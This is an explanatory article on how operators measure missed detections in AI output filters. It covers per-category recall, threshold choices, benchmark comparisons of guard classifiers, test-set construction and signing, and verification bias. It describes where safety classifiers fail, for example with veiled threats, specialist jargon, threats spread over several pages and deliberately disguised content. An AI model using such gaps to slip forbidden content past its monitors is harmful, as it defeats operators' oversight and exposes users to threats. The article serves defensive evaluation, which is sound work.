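# Missed detections in AI output filters: measuring accuracy by category, signing test sets and alerting on degradation

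## What an output filter decides and what counts as a miss

An output filter checks what an AI system produces and acts on anything the operator has forbidden. Its core is an output classifier, a model that scores or labels responses for forbidden content. Operators divide that content into categories, such as self-harm, threats or sexual content, each with its own definition. A threshold converts the classifier's score into a decision about whether the response contains forbidden content. If it does, the filter follows the policy rule, which is the operator's written statement of what is forbidden and what happens when it is detected.

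Operators use filters because safety training sometimes fails. In its guidance for developers who build on generative models, Google warns that a model can produce harmful content even after safety tuning and with a well-designed prompt, and recommends classifiers that cover all of a developer's content policies. Google also notes that classifiers make mistakes. They can flag permitted content, which is a false positive, or fail to flag forbidden content, which is a false negative, or miss. Operators tend to find out about false positives because the user sees a refusal and may complain. A miss often leaves only an ordinary low score in the log, so operators have to search for misses to know how many there are.

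### One response on its way through the filter

In an invented example, a user of a chat app asks for help with a message to a former partner, and the model drafts: "I know what time you leave work. Think about that before you ignore me again." The operator's policy forbids threats, including veiled ones.

The classifier gives the draft a score between 0 and 1 in each category, with 0.31 for harassment, 0.22 for threats, 0.04 for violence and almost nothing for the rest. The filter compares each score with the threshold for that category, which is 0.5 for all of them in this example. No score reaches 0.5, so no policy rule applies and the user gets the draft. An explicit promise to hurt the former partner might have scored 0.9 for threats. The filter would then have applied the rule for threats, which could be to block the response, log it or send it to a human reviewer.

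Published systems work in much the same way. In *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail from Alibaba's AAIG team, each category has its own threshold, with separate settings for user queries and model responses. The application then reports the flagged content, interrupts the response or steers it. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free classifier that returns a flag and a score for each of 13 categories. The guide recommends using them for logging, routing and review queues, and warns developers not to treat a score as an automatic decision to block. Even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* includes a stricter sample configuration, which blocks whatever OpenAI's model flags and any other text with a violence score above 0.5.

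The threshold can be a severity level instead of a number. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that sort content into four levels: safe, low, medium and high. In one configuration that Microsoft documents, the filter removes medium and high and lets low through. If the classifier rates a threat "low" when it should be "medium", the threat reaches the user, even though the classifier rated it above "safe".

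A flag is also different from a block. Microsoft lets approved customers choose an "annotate only" setting, which returns the labels and blocks nothing. Forbidden text then reaches users even when the classifier flags it correctly, because the operator chose not to block it. When a service streams its answer, the user may also have read the first half before the classifier flags the second. Neither case is a miss, which here means an item that belongs to a forbidden category and gets no flag.

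### Three failures that look the same from outside

Neither the user nor the recipient can tell why the filter let the message through. Each of the three possible reasons needs a different repair.

The rule may not cover the content. If the policy forbids only explicit threats of violence, a filter that passes a veiled threat worked as written, and a better classifier would change nothing. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar gap. The company's first safeguards prioritised acute self-harm, and ChatGPT might not recognise the danger when a user who has not slept for two nights says he can drive around the clock. The example concerns the chatbot's behaviour more than a filter, but the remedy also starts with somebody deciding that the safeguards should cover such cases.

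A filter can also fail when the rule covers the content but the classifier does not recognise it. The draft message is an example, since the policy forbids veiled threats and the classifier gave it a score of 0.22. Only this kind of failure is strictly a miss, and it is the kind that a set of labelled examples can measure. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some content that should have been blocked got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting thresholds in response. It did not say how often this happened.

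Some misses occur because the classifier cannot assess certain types of input for every category. Only six of the 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation model work on images. For the other seven, including harassment and hate, an image sent without text gets a score of 0. An operator who stores only the scores cannot distinguish that 0 from a confident negative, but a separate field in the result lists the input types each score applies to.

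The last possibility is that the classifier never ran. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, and the only sign is an error object in the response. Whoever keeps the service running is responsible for fixing this.

### Counting the outcomes

Suppose the operator of the chat app collects 1,000 responses and has people read all of them for threats. They find 10. The classifier, at its threshold of 0.5, flags 8 responses, of which 3 are real threats. Every response falls into one of four cells:

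| | Contains a threat | Contains no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false positives, FP) | 8 |
| Not flagged | 7 (false negatives, FN: the misses) | 985 (true negatives, TN) | 992 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells:

| Measure | Question | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of real threats did the classifier flag? | TP / (TP + FN) | 3/10 = 30% |
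| Miss rate | What share did it let through? | FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall | 7/10 = 70% |
| Precision | What share of flags were right? | TP / (TP + FP) | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| False-positive rate | What share of permitted responses did it flag? | FP / (FP + TN) | 5/990 ≈ 0.5% |
| Accuracy | What share of all answers were right? | (TP + TN) / all | 988/1,000 = 98.8% |

The filter misses seven threats in ten, yet the accuracy in the last line is high because 990 of the 1,000 responses are harmless and almost any classifier gets those right. A filter that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.0%. Google teaches the same point with an example of 100 tumours, of which 9 are malignant. A model that finds only one of the nine is 91% accurate, the same as a model that calls every tumour benign.

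Accuracy can fall even when the filter catches more threats. As Google points out, all these measures are calculated at one fixed threshold and change with it. If the operator lowers the threshold for threats to 0.2, the classifier might catch 6 of the 10 threats, including the message to the former partner, but wrongly flag 40 harmless responses. The miss rate would fall from 70% to 40%, but accuracy would also fall, to 95.6%, because of the 35 extra false positives. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much worse a missed threat is than a needless refusal, and accuracy counts both errors equally.

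In live traffic the imbalance can be much greater than one in a hundred. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures measure signs of distress rather than forbidden outputs, but they give an idea of how rare sensitive content can be. If threats made up 0.05% of responses, a million responses would contain 500. The original classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch 150, miss 350 and raise about 5,050 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to 99.5%, while its precision would drop to about 3%. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common violations are, so an operator can estimate them on a test set that has far more violations than real traffic, provided the examples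 resemble real traffic. Precision does depend on how common violations are, so a figure from such a test set would not apply to real traffic.

Published comparisons often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.33 for the original table. F1 is better than accuracy for rare content because it ignores true negatives. But it combines misses and false alarms into one number, so two classifiers with the same F1 can have very different miss rates.

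An average over categories can also hide differences between them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports results for each category as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the two measures across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. The scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Part of that spread may come from how common each category is in the test data, which affects AUPRC, but a good result for sexual content does not guarantee a good result for threats.

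An operator who measures accuracy by category must also decide which flags count as detections. The Meta paper *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) compared moderation tools by taking each tool's highest score across its categories, so a flag for any category counted as a detection. That is reasonable if every flag blocks the output in the same way. But if the operator sends threats to a human reviewer and just logs insults, a threat flagged only as an insult never reaches the reviewer, and the operator should count it as a missed threat.

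### Reference labels, held-out data and signatures

Filling in the table requires knowing which responses are threats. This is recorded in the reference label, the answer treated as correct for an item under a stated version of the policy. The label is a judgement, and raters sometimes disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when they rated ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations as desirable or undesirable.

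The policy behind the label matters as much as the judge. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier that can answer "controversial", as well as "safe" or "unsafe", when the harmfulness of content depends on the application. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the largest version had an F1 of 91.4 (out of 100) in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, it had 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The classifier was the same each time, and the scores differed because of how well each mode matched the policy that the labellers had followed.

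Held-out items are labelled items that the developer uses only for measurement, not for training or tuning. They are needed because a classifier that does well on examples it was trained on may not do well on new ones. Inan and colleagues randomly split their 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, using three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation. Only 96 responses in their data were in the self-harm category, so the evaluation set would have contained about 24 of them. With so few, one more miss lowers recall by about four percentage points.

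A signed test set includes a digitally signed manifest that lists each file with its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the files or the manifest have changed since signing, but not whether the labels were right.

### Two common classifier designs

One design gives a separate probability for each category. Mozilla.ai, which publishes a software library that wraps many such classifiers, documents one of them in *DuoGuard*. This small multilingual model scores text in 12 categories independently, so a single text can trigger several. The library flags a category when its probability is strictly above 0.5, unless the developer sets another threshold. A score of exactly 0.5 therefore passes by default, and a test has to apply the same rule as the deployed filter.

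The other design is a language model that answers in words. Inan and colleagues gave theirs a prompt with the categories, their descriptions and the conversation. The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Because the categories are in the prompt, a developer can try a new one without retraining. The probability that the model assigns to its first word can serve as a score, but software does not always keep it. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper for a later version of the model, with 14 categories. The wrapper marks a text as invalid if the answer contains "unsafe". It returns no score, so an operator who uses it that way has no threshold to lower when misses turn up.

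*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a model family with both designs: a generative version, and a streaming version that classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) as the main model produces it. Some newer guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a reasoning guard and a small label-only classifier on the same data and found that the reasoning did not improve accuracy, while the small model needed roughly a hundredth of the computation. Na adds that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. The four cells of the table apply to either design.

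### The order of work

The procedure for finding misses draws on machine-learning evaluation, software signing and statistical monitoring. The full sequence of steps is a recommendation and is not taken from any one developer's documented routine.

The operator first builds a test set of violating and permitted examples for each category, then runs the deployed classifier on it at the deployed thresholds to measure recall and the false-positive rate. Each category's results include a confidence interval because the counts are small. The operator then signs the version of the set that produced those results and keeps it out of reach of the people and processes that train and tune the classifier. After every change to the classifier, a threshold or the policy, the operator reruns the test on each route by which output reaches people. The change may come from a supplier. OpenAI, for example,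 plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and tells developers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. Because a fixed set cannot include future slang or users, the operator also samples live traffic and has people label it. The operator sets up alerts last, because an alert on falling recall needs an earlier figure for comparison.

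## Why classifiers miss forbidden content, and how often in published tests

A classifier learns from labelled examples and is most accurate on text that resembles them. The message to the former partner contains no violent words, so it resembles thousands of harmless messages about someone's working day, and the classifier scores it at 0.22 for threats. Other misses are due more to the threshold or the list of categories than to the text.

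### Text that is hard to classify

A message can imply harm without stating it. "Lovely bakery. It would be a shame if something happened to the ovens" is a threat if a racketeer writes it and a sales pitch if an insurance agent does, and the classifier may have no information about who is writing to whom.

Specialist vocabulary also hides harm. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset valuations. A haircut is the amount a lender takes off an asset's value to allow for risk. A banker would recognise an attempt to mislead somebody about risk, but a classifier trained on everyday conversation may give the request a low score. The team trained its classifier, ExpGuard, on general examples and on examples from finance, medicine and law. Without the specialist examples, the F1 score on specialist prompts fell from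 93.3 to 85.3 (out of 100), while the score on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. Jargon may matter less in responses because a full answer usually explains details that a short request omits.

Classifiers have fewer training examples in less common languages. A classifier can learn from the many gangster stories in its English training data that "sleeping with the fishes" means being dead, but it may read a comparable Maltese idiom as a remark about the sea. Suppliers often name the languages they support. Llama Guard 3, for example, added French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai to English. Choi and colleagues tested only English, and an operator whose users write in Maltese has no reason to expect the English miss rate to apply.

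Filters can also miss forbidden content when its meaning is spread over a long response. Some filters score a response in pieces, because the classifier accepts a limited length of text or because the service streams its answer. For example, a model might draft a three-page letter to a neighbour. The first page mentions that the neighbour walks his dog by the canal at six every morning, and the last page ends with "I'll be at the canal tomorrow. Bring the money." A classifier that scores each page separately may miss the implied threat, because the first page contains only a remark about his routine and the last appears to be a request for repayment.

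There is some indirect evidence that context helps classifiers. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on a dataset, also known as GuardSet-X, built from more than 150 published safety policies. It compared the 14 strongest on conversations and on single statements or instructions. On conversations, 12 of the 14 had a higher F1 for code generation and 13 for cybersecurity. But the two formats used different items, and the study did not cut up long responses, so the comparison cannot show how many misses cutting causes.

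Some users also disguise forbidden content on purpose, and Kang and colleagues found that this lowered detection in all five leading classifiers they attacked.

### Thresholds and categories that let content through

A classifier can give forbidden content a fairly high score and still miss it, because the threshold for blocking may be higher. Suppose a homework site's filter keeps blocking essays about the First World War, so the operator raises the threshold for violence from 0.5 to 0.8. The essays now get through, but so does a threat that scores 0.7.

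Choi and colleagues' results show how much a published miss rate can depend on the classifier's threshold. They compared ExpGuard with WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, on responses in the three specialist fields. At their default settings, WildGuard missed 37.1% of violating responses and ExpGuard missed 10.5%, but ExpGuard also wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe responses, against 1.1% for WildGuard. When the researchers allowed both classifiers to flag 1% of safe responses, both missed 35.8% of the violating ones. At 5%, ExpGuard missed 13.4% and WildGuard 18.0%. Most of the gap at the default settings therefore came from the thresholds. The effect was larger for Google's ShieldGemma, which missed 94.4% of violating responses at its default setting, with almost no false positives, but would have missed 41.5% at a threshold that allowed 5%. The 1% figures are rough because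 the set has only one or two hundred safe responses in each field, so 1% is one or two responses.

Many suppliers seem to prefer misses to false alarms. Kang and colleagues found an average precision of 0.701 and an average recall of 0.479 on social media content, using a test set with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe items.

Misses also occur when the classifier's categories do not match the operator's. If the homework site forbids swearing, it needs a classifier that treats swearing as a violation. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* lists 23 categories for one of NVIDIA's classifiers, including separate ones for profanity, threats and harassment. ExpGuard has 13 categories, including harassment and incitement to violence, but none named profanity or threats. A classifier with categories like ExpGuard's can pass a swear word and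 be correct by its own definitions, but the operator would still count a miss.

This kind of mismatch probably explains the worst scores in Choi and colleagues' test. OpenAI's moderation service and two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, all had an F1 below 1 out of 100 on the specialist items. These tools look for things like insults, hate and violence, while much of the test set consists of courteous advice on fraud or medical procedures. Choi and colleagues treat the low scores as a weakness with specialised content, but better recognition of financial terms would not help a classifier that has no category for fraud.

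### Fourteen classifiers on 79,331 items

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of recall by category. The researchers ran 14 open models on 79,331 English items from four public datasets, of which they counted 43,393 as unsafe and 35,938 as safe. They kept only items that fitted eight categories of their own, which they placed under the safety heading of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

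Overall recall ranged from 84.0% for the Qwen Team's classifier to 15.8% for MetaHateBERT, a small model built to detect hate speech. The table shows nine of the 14 classifiers, with false-positive rates calculated from the recall and precision that Harsh and colleagues published.

| Classifier | Recall, all unsafe items | False-positive rate | Recall, self-harm | Recall, threats | Recall, profanity |
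|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46% | 97.7% | 72.6% | 76.3% |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 77.3% | 31% | 93.1% | 61.2% | 85.0% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 96.0% | 57.7% | 56.0% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 31% | 99.4% | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 36% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 92.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 96.0% | 34.3% | 14.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 81.5% | 20.5% | 12.1% |
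| GPT-OSS Safeguard (OpenAI) | 24.9% | 7% | 61.3% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 10% | 4.6% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

Averaged over all 14 models, recall was highest for self-harm (78%), followed by violence (71%), hate speech (62%), sexual content (59%), health misinformation (57%), harassment (54%), profanity (51%) and threats (43%).

No classifier led in every category. MD-Judge had the best recall for violence, self-harm and health misinformation, and Qwen Guard for hate speech, sexual content and threats. EthicalEye ranked eighth overall and first for harassment and profanity, but it caught only 18.6% of violent items. PoliteGuard, which Intel built to judge politeness, caught 84.0% of harassment but 40.1% of violence. This gap is unsurprising because a request for violence can be polite.

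Size did not predict recall either. The models ranged from 110 million to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. The largest, GPT-OSS Safeguard, came second to last. It applies whatever policy its user writes into the prompt, so its result also depends on the policies Harsh and colleagues wrote for it.

In tests by Harsh and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had the most striking split, missing 18.9% of items in "explicit" categories and 83.0% in "implicit" ones. They suggest that it relies on keywords more than on meaning, but they do not define "explicit" or "implicit". The first figure equals the average of its miss rates for violence and self-harm, and the second is very close to the average for harassment, profanity and threats. Profanity is explicit, though, and a classifier that relied on keywords should detect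 it well, but Llama Guard 4 missed 87.9% of the profanity items. A difference between what Meta trained the model to flag and what the benchmark counts as unsafe would explain that figure better.

### How one label moved recall by 37 points

Qwen Guard owes its first place to a decision about its "controversial" label, which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. They also published the result of the opposite choice:

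| "Controversial" counted as | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | about 7% |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | about 46% |

Qwen Guard gave the same answers both times. Counting "controversial" as unsafe added about 16,000 detections and moved it from tenth place to first, but also meant that it flagged nearly half of the safe items. Harsh and colleagues accept this because they regard a miss as worse than a false alarm, and they rank the models by recall. But a filter that blocks everything would come first in a ranking by recall alone. In the chat app from the previous section, where 990 of every thousand responses are harmless, a false-positive rate of 46% would mean about 455 needless flags per thousand responses. An operator might well decide to let "controversial" responses through, in which case the miss rate in this test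 is 53%.

NVIDIA's Aegis classifiers raise the same problem. The Defensive version treats borderline content, labelled "needs caution", as unsafe, and the Permissive version treats it as safe. In Choi and colleagues' test on specialist responses, Defensive missed 22.0% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 9.4% of safe ones, while Permissive missed 65.4% and wrongly flagged 1.0%. NVIDIA trained the two versions separately, so their treatment of borderline content may not explain the whole difference. Still, a recall figure for either family is of little use unless the operator knows how the tester counted the middle label and the deployed filter counts it the same way.

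### How reliable the benchmark's figures are

In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 31,583 of the 43,393 unsafe items come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text with toxicity scores from another classifier, Perspective. The researchers counted an item as unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5, so for nearly three quarters of the unsafe items, recall measures how often a classifier agrees with Perspective. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 also doubled Llama Guard 4's recall, from 24.9% to 50.0%, with no change to the classifier. Qwen Guard, Nemotron Safety and WildGuard had the highest recall at every cut-off, so the order of the leading models depends less on the cut-off than the percentages do.

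Some labels may also describe text that the classifiers never received. Each item in RealToxicityPrompts has a prompt and a continuation. Harsh and colleagues averaged the scores of the two but gave the classifiers only the prompt. If the prompt is "He opened the door and told them" and the continuation is abusive, the label can be "unsafe", and a classifier that marks the harmless prompt "safe" is counted as missing it. The reverse can happen when a nasty prompt has a mild continuation. BeaverTails, the second-largest source, may have a similar problem, because Choi and colleagues describe its labels as applying to prompt-response pairs.

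Part of the gap between 78% for self-harm and 43% for threats may reflect the source of the labels rather than the difficulty of recognising threats. All the self-harm items come from BeaverTails, which people labelled, whereas most of the threat items come from RealToxicityPrompts. All 11 classifiers built on large language models had higher recall on BeaverTails than on RealToxicityPrompts; for Llama Guard 4, recall was 63.1% against 22.0%.

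Most category figures don't have a clear item count behind them. Harsh and colleagues list 17,187 items for threats and 5,600 for profanity, but their eight category counts add up to 78,380, far more than the 43,393 unsafe items. The counts may include safe items, or the same item more than once, so the 43% for threats may not be based on 17,187 real threats. Only self-harm has a clear count, 173 items. MD-Judge, the best classifier for self-harm, missed one of them, Qwen Guard missed four and Llama Guard 4 missed 32.

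The false-positive rates also come from a narrow sample. Every safe item is from RealToxicityPrompts, so the rates measure how often the classifiers flag text from the milder part of one collection. They are weak evidence of how often the classifiers would flag harmless answers to questions about homework or medication.

Finally, the researchers excluded answers that their software could not read. For GuardReasoner, they report a recall of 51.1% in one place and a miss rate of 39.0% in another, although the two should add up to 100%. The figures are compatible if the model gave no readable answer for about a fifth of the unsafe items. A deployed filter cannot exclude such cases because it has to either block the response or let it through. Any forbidden content it lets through reaches the user, as with any other miss.

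### Prompts and responses give different miss rates

Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only prompts, a serious limitation for anyone who runs an output filter. Artificial Analysis also tested only prompts in the comparison it produced in partnership with NVIDIA, one of the suppliers compared. It left the response blank for all 7,232 prompts, even though its article describes output filters as a separate layer that catches different failures.

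Choi and colleagues measured the two separately, both on their own specialist test set and on public ones. WildGuardTest, one of the public sets, has labels for both prompts and responses, so it allows a comparison within a single source. These are the miss rates for five of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Specialist prompts | Specialist responses | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest responses |
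|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 10.5% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Aegis Defensive | 21.9% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| WildGuard | 24.7% | 37.1% | 14.9% | 32.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 41.8% | 23.9% | 34.6% | 38.4% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 89.6% | 94.4% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

On WildGuardTest, six of the eight classifiers that Choi and colleagues tested on both kinds of text missed a larger share of responses than of prompts. WildGuard's miss rate was more than twice as high for responses. On the specialist set, however, Llama Guard 3 did much better on responses than on prompts. An operator therefore cannot estimate the miss rate for responses by applying a standard correction to the rate for prompts.

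The specialist figures come from a fairly small test set. The published percentages imply that ExpGuard missed 14 of 318 violating responses in finance, 40 of 199 in medicine and 11 of 156 in law. Its miss rate is low partly because the same team produced its training data and the test set by the same method. The labels are also less certain in some fields than in others. Three language models assigned them, and people with banking experience then checked the finance items, but nobody with comparable expertise checked medicine or law. All three models chose the same category for 76% of the finance samples but only 50% of the medical ones. WildGuard missed 54.3% of violating medical responses and 29.6% of financial ones, and wrong labels could account for some of that difference.

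Choi and colleagues report results by professional field, not by type of harm, so their paper has no miss rate for threats or self-harm in responses.

### Variation between categories and versions

Kang and colleagues tested classifiers on a much longer list of risks, with over 400 categories in eight domains. Performance varied widely across categories. In the part based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. They also published recall by domain. Llama Guard 4 caught 54.8% of violations in the part on messaging platforms and 3.4% in the part based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The smaller of IBM's two Granite Guardian models caught 81.6% in the messaging part and 87.8% in the GDPR part.

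A newer version of a classifier can be worse in a particular category. Across four generations of Llama Guard, the average F1 on the Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third generation to 0.734 in the fourth, and recall on the GDPR items fell from 60.2% in the second generation to 3.4% in the fourth. An operator who upgraded because the average had improved could have lost most of the filter's ability to detect one kind of violation.

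The dataset has about 100,000 items in 400 categories, or around 250 per category on average, and roughly half of those are safe. Kang and colleagues used language models to write the violating items from the policy rules and a harmless counterpart for each, so the items are not messages from real users. The test is demanding because the safe items deal with the same subjects as the unsafe ones.

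### What an operator can take from these tests

Suppose the operator of the chat app uses Llama Guard 4 and wants to know what share of threats it misses. Harsh and colleagues report a miss rate of 79.5%. The app's rate could be lower, because many of the benchmark's labels come from Perspective and may not match the app's definition of a threat. It could be higher if most threats in the app are veiled, or if many users write in a language that Meta did not train the model for. The operator may also use a different threshold, and the classifier may have been trained on some of the public test items. Nobody can work out the combined effect of these differences from the published numbers.

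The tests give the operator good reason not to rely on a supplier's overall score. Three research teams, using different items and different sets of classifiers, all found large differences between categories or fields, and high miss rates at default settings were common. A published miss rate of 79.5% for threats is a reason to test that category early, include plenty of veiled threats, and try a second classifier on the same items. Qwen Guard missed 27.4% of the threats in the same benchmark, though with many more false alarms.

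## Building a test set for each category

To measure its miss rate for threats, the chat app's operator needs a test set built from its own policy. The procedure below combines steps from several research teams.

### Turning a policy rule into a labelling guide

"No threats, including veiled ones" may be clear enough for users, but two people who label responses by it will soon disagree. One will call "You'll regret this" a threat and the other will call it sulking. A labelling guide settles such cases in advance. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a classifier that applies whatever written policy it receives. Their policies all have the same parts: a definition, a list of what violates the policy, a list of exceptions, and borderline examples. The chat app's guide for threats could follow the same format:

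| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Text that states or implies an intention to harm a real person |
| Violates | Explicit threats; a person's routine, home or family mentioned together with a demand |
| Permitted | Dialogue in fiction, news reports, figures of speech, warnings of legal action |
| Borderline, violates | "I know what time you leave work. Think about that before you ignore me again." |
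| Borderline, permitted | "I know what time you leave work, so I've booked the table for seven." |

Chakrabarti and colleagues left out criteria that a reader cannot judge from the text, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Some items will still depend on missing facts. In *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, annotators treat such cases as undetermined or pass them to an adjudicator. The remark about the bakery's ovens is such a case if the labeller cannot tell who is speaking. The operator should count undetermined items separately and leave them out when calculating recall.

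A trial run shows where the guide is vague. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 100 posts from the social network Bluesky. The annotators then reviewed every disagreement and wrote rules for cases such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism.

Chakrabarti and colleagues automated part of this work. They had a language model reword each policy, used an AI tool to label the same texts under both versions, and read the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. This method finds vague wording quickly, but if the tool makes the same mistake under both versions, the labels match and nobody reads the text. It is therefore better for drafting a guide than for labelling the test set.

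### Where the items come from

Each item should contain what the deployed classifier receives, which is the response and, for some classifiers, the conversation before it. The operator pairs violating items with permitted ones that closely resemble them. If every threat in the set mentioned a former partner and every permitted item were a recipe, a classifier that flagged all mentions of former partners would get a perfect score. *HateModerate* (2023), a test of hate-speech classifiers, reports separate failure rates for hateful and non-hateful examples under each policy rule, so a classifier that flags indiscriminately has a high failure rate on the non-hateful examples.

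Items can come from four sources, and each has gaps:

| Source | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed live traffic | Real wording and real situations | Rare violations, unless people read a great deal |
| Expert-written examples | Known hard cases and specialist knowledge | Anything the experts did not think of |
| Model-generated examples | Large numbers without users' data | Ambiguous and untidy cases |
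| Public benchmarks | Free and ready to use | The operator's own policy and users |

Live traffic is the most realistic source of test examples, but also the slowest. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 1,000 random Bluesky posts and judged 27 unsafe, too few to measure a filter's accuracy on any single kind of harm. If threats made up 0.05% of the chat app's responses, people would have to read about 2,000 responses to find one.

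A language model can quickly write many threats for a test set, but they may sound alike. *Fence* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that must tell synthetic text from real text, and they list vagueness, unnatural coherence and forced use of technical terms as signs of synthetic text. In that task, the harmful text is synthetic and the safe text is real. A classifier could score well on a test set divided the same way just by recognising a language model's style, so the operator should include both violating and permitted items in the synthetic text and in the real text.

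Newer models also tend to refuse to write harmful responses, so Choi and colleagues used an early version of Mistral-7B to generate those in ExpGuard's data. An operator whose app runs on a much newer model can't assume that that model's harmful responses would read the same way.

Public benchmarks use their own definitions, and Chakrabarti and colleagues say that most do not disclose the guidelines their raters followed. They needed outside data for seven kinds of harm and found datasets with published guidelines for only two, hate speech and toxicity, but not for threats. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined parts of nine safety datasets and relabelled everything. It found that the datasets gave similar violations different names, and that some used only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The operator of the chat app would also have to relabel public data, using its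 own guide.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results from testing a classifier on synthetic items. The classifier separates harmful conversations about nuclear technology from benign ones (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 21 August 2025). The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers, and then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that the company was allowed to see it.

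Neither side could share its best examples, because the NNSA's were classified and Anthropic's were private conversations. Anthropic instead used sample prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the classifier on them, and the NNSA checked the results against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach and repeated the cycle.

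The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an accuracy of 96.2%. Since every error was a miss, these figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would then contain about 80 benign prompts and 220 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed about 11. Having no false positives on 80 benign prompts is encouraging, but the true false-positive rate could still be a few per cent. Anthropic also does not say whether it kept the prompts behind the final figures out of the earlier rounds, so 94.8% may not be a held-out result.

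Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic, where conversations were less clear-cut than the test prompts. After events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic published no miss rate for real traffic.

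### Why flagged content overstates recall

An operator short of examples can't measure missed detections with the filter's log of flagged responses. The log's examples are real and easy to find, but it leaves out every response the filter missed. In the chat app's sample of 1,000 responses, the filter flagged eight, including three threats, and missed seven other threats. A test on the eight logged responses would give a recall for threats of 3/3, or 100%, when the true recall is 3/10, or 30%.

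Majumdar and colleagues found the same effect at Bluesky, whose moderation service combines automated rules with human moderators. The service's recall was necessarily 100% on posts it had already labelled, but 12% on random posts. The paper also reports that the service flagged 0.6% of the random posts, all correctly, which would put recall nearer 22%. Both figures are based on 27 unsafe posts.

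The team also collected 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. Searching near known violations is therefore a good way to find misses, but it can't be used to estimate recall. The service had labelled none of these posts, so its recall on them was zero by design. An operator could produce any recall from 0 to 100% by changing the mix of labelled and unlabelled posts.

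Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall) comes out too high. Statistical corrections exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* reports that they are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Labelling some unflagged responses is safer than relying on a correction.

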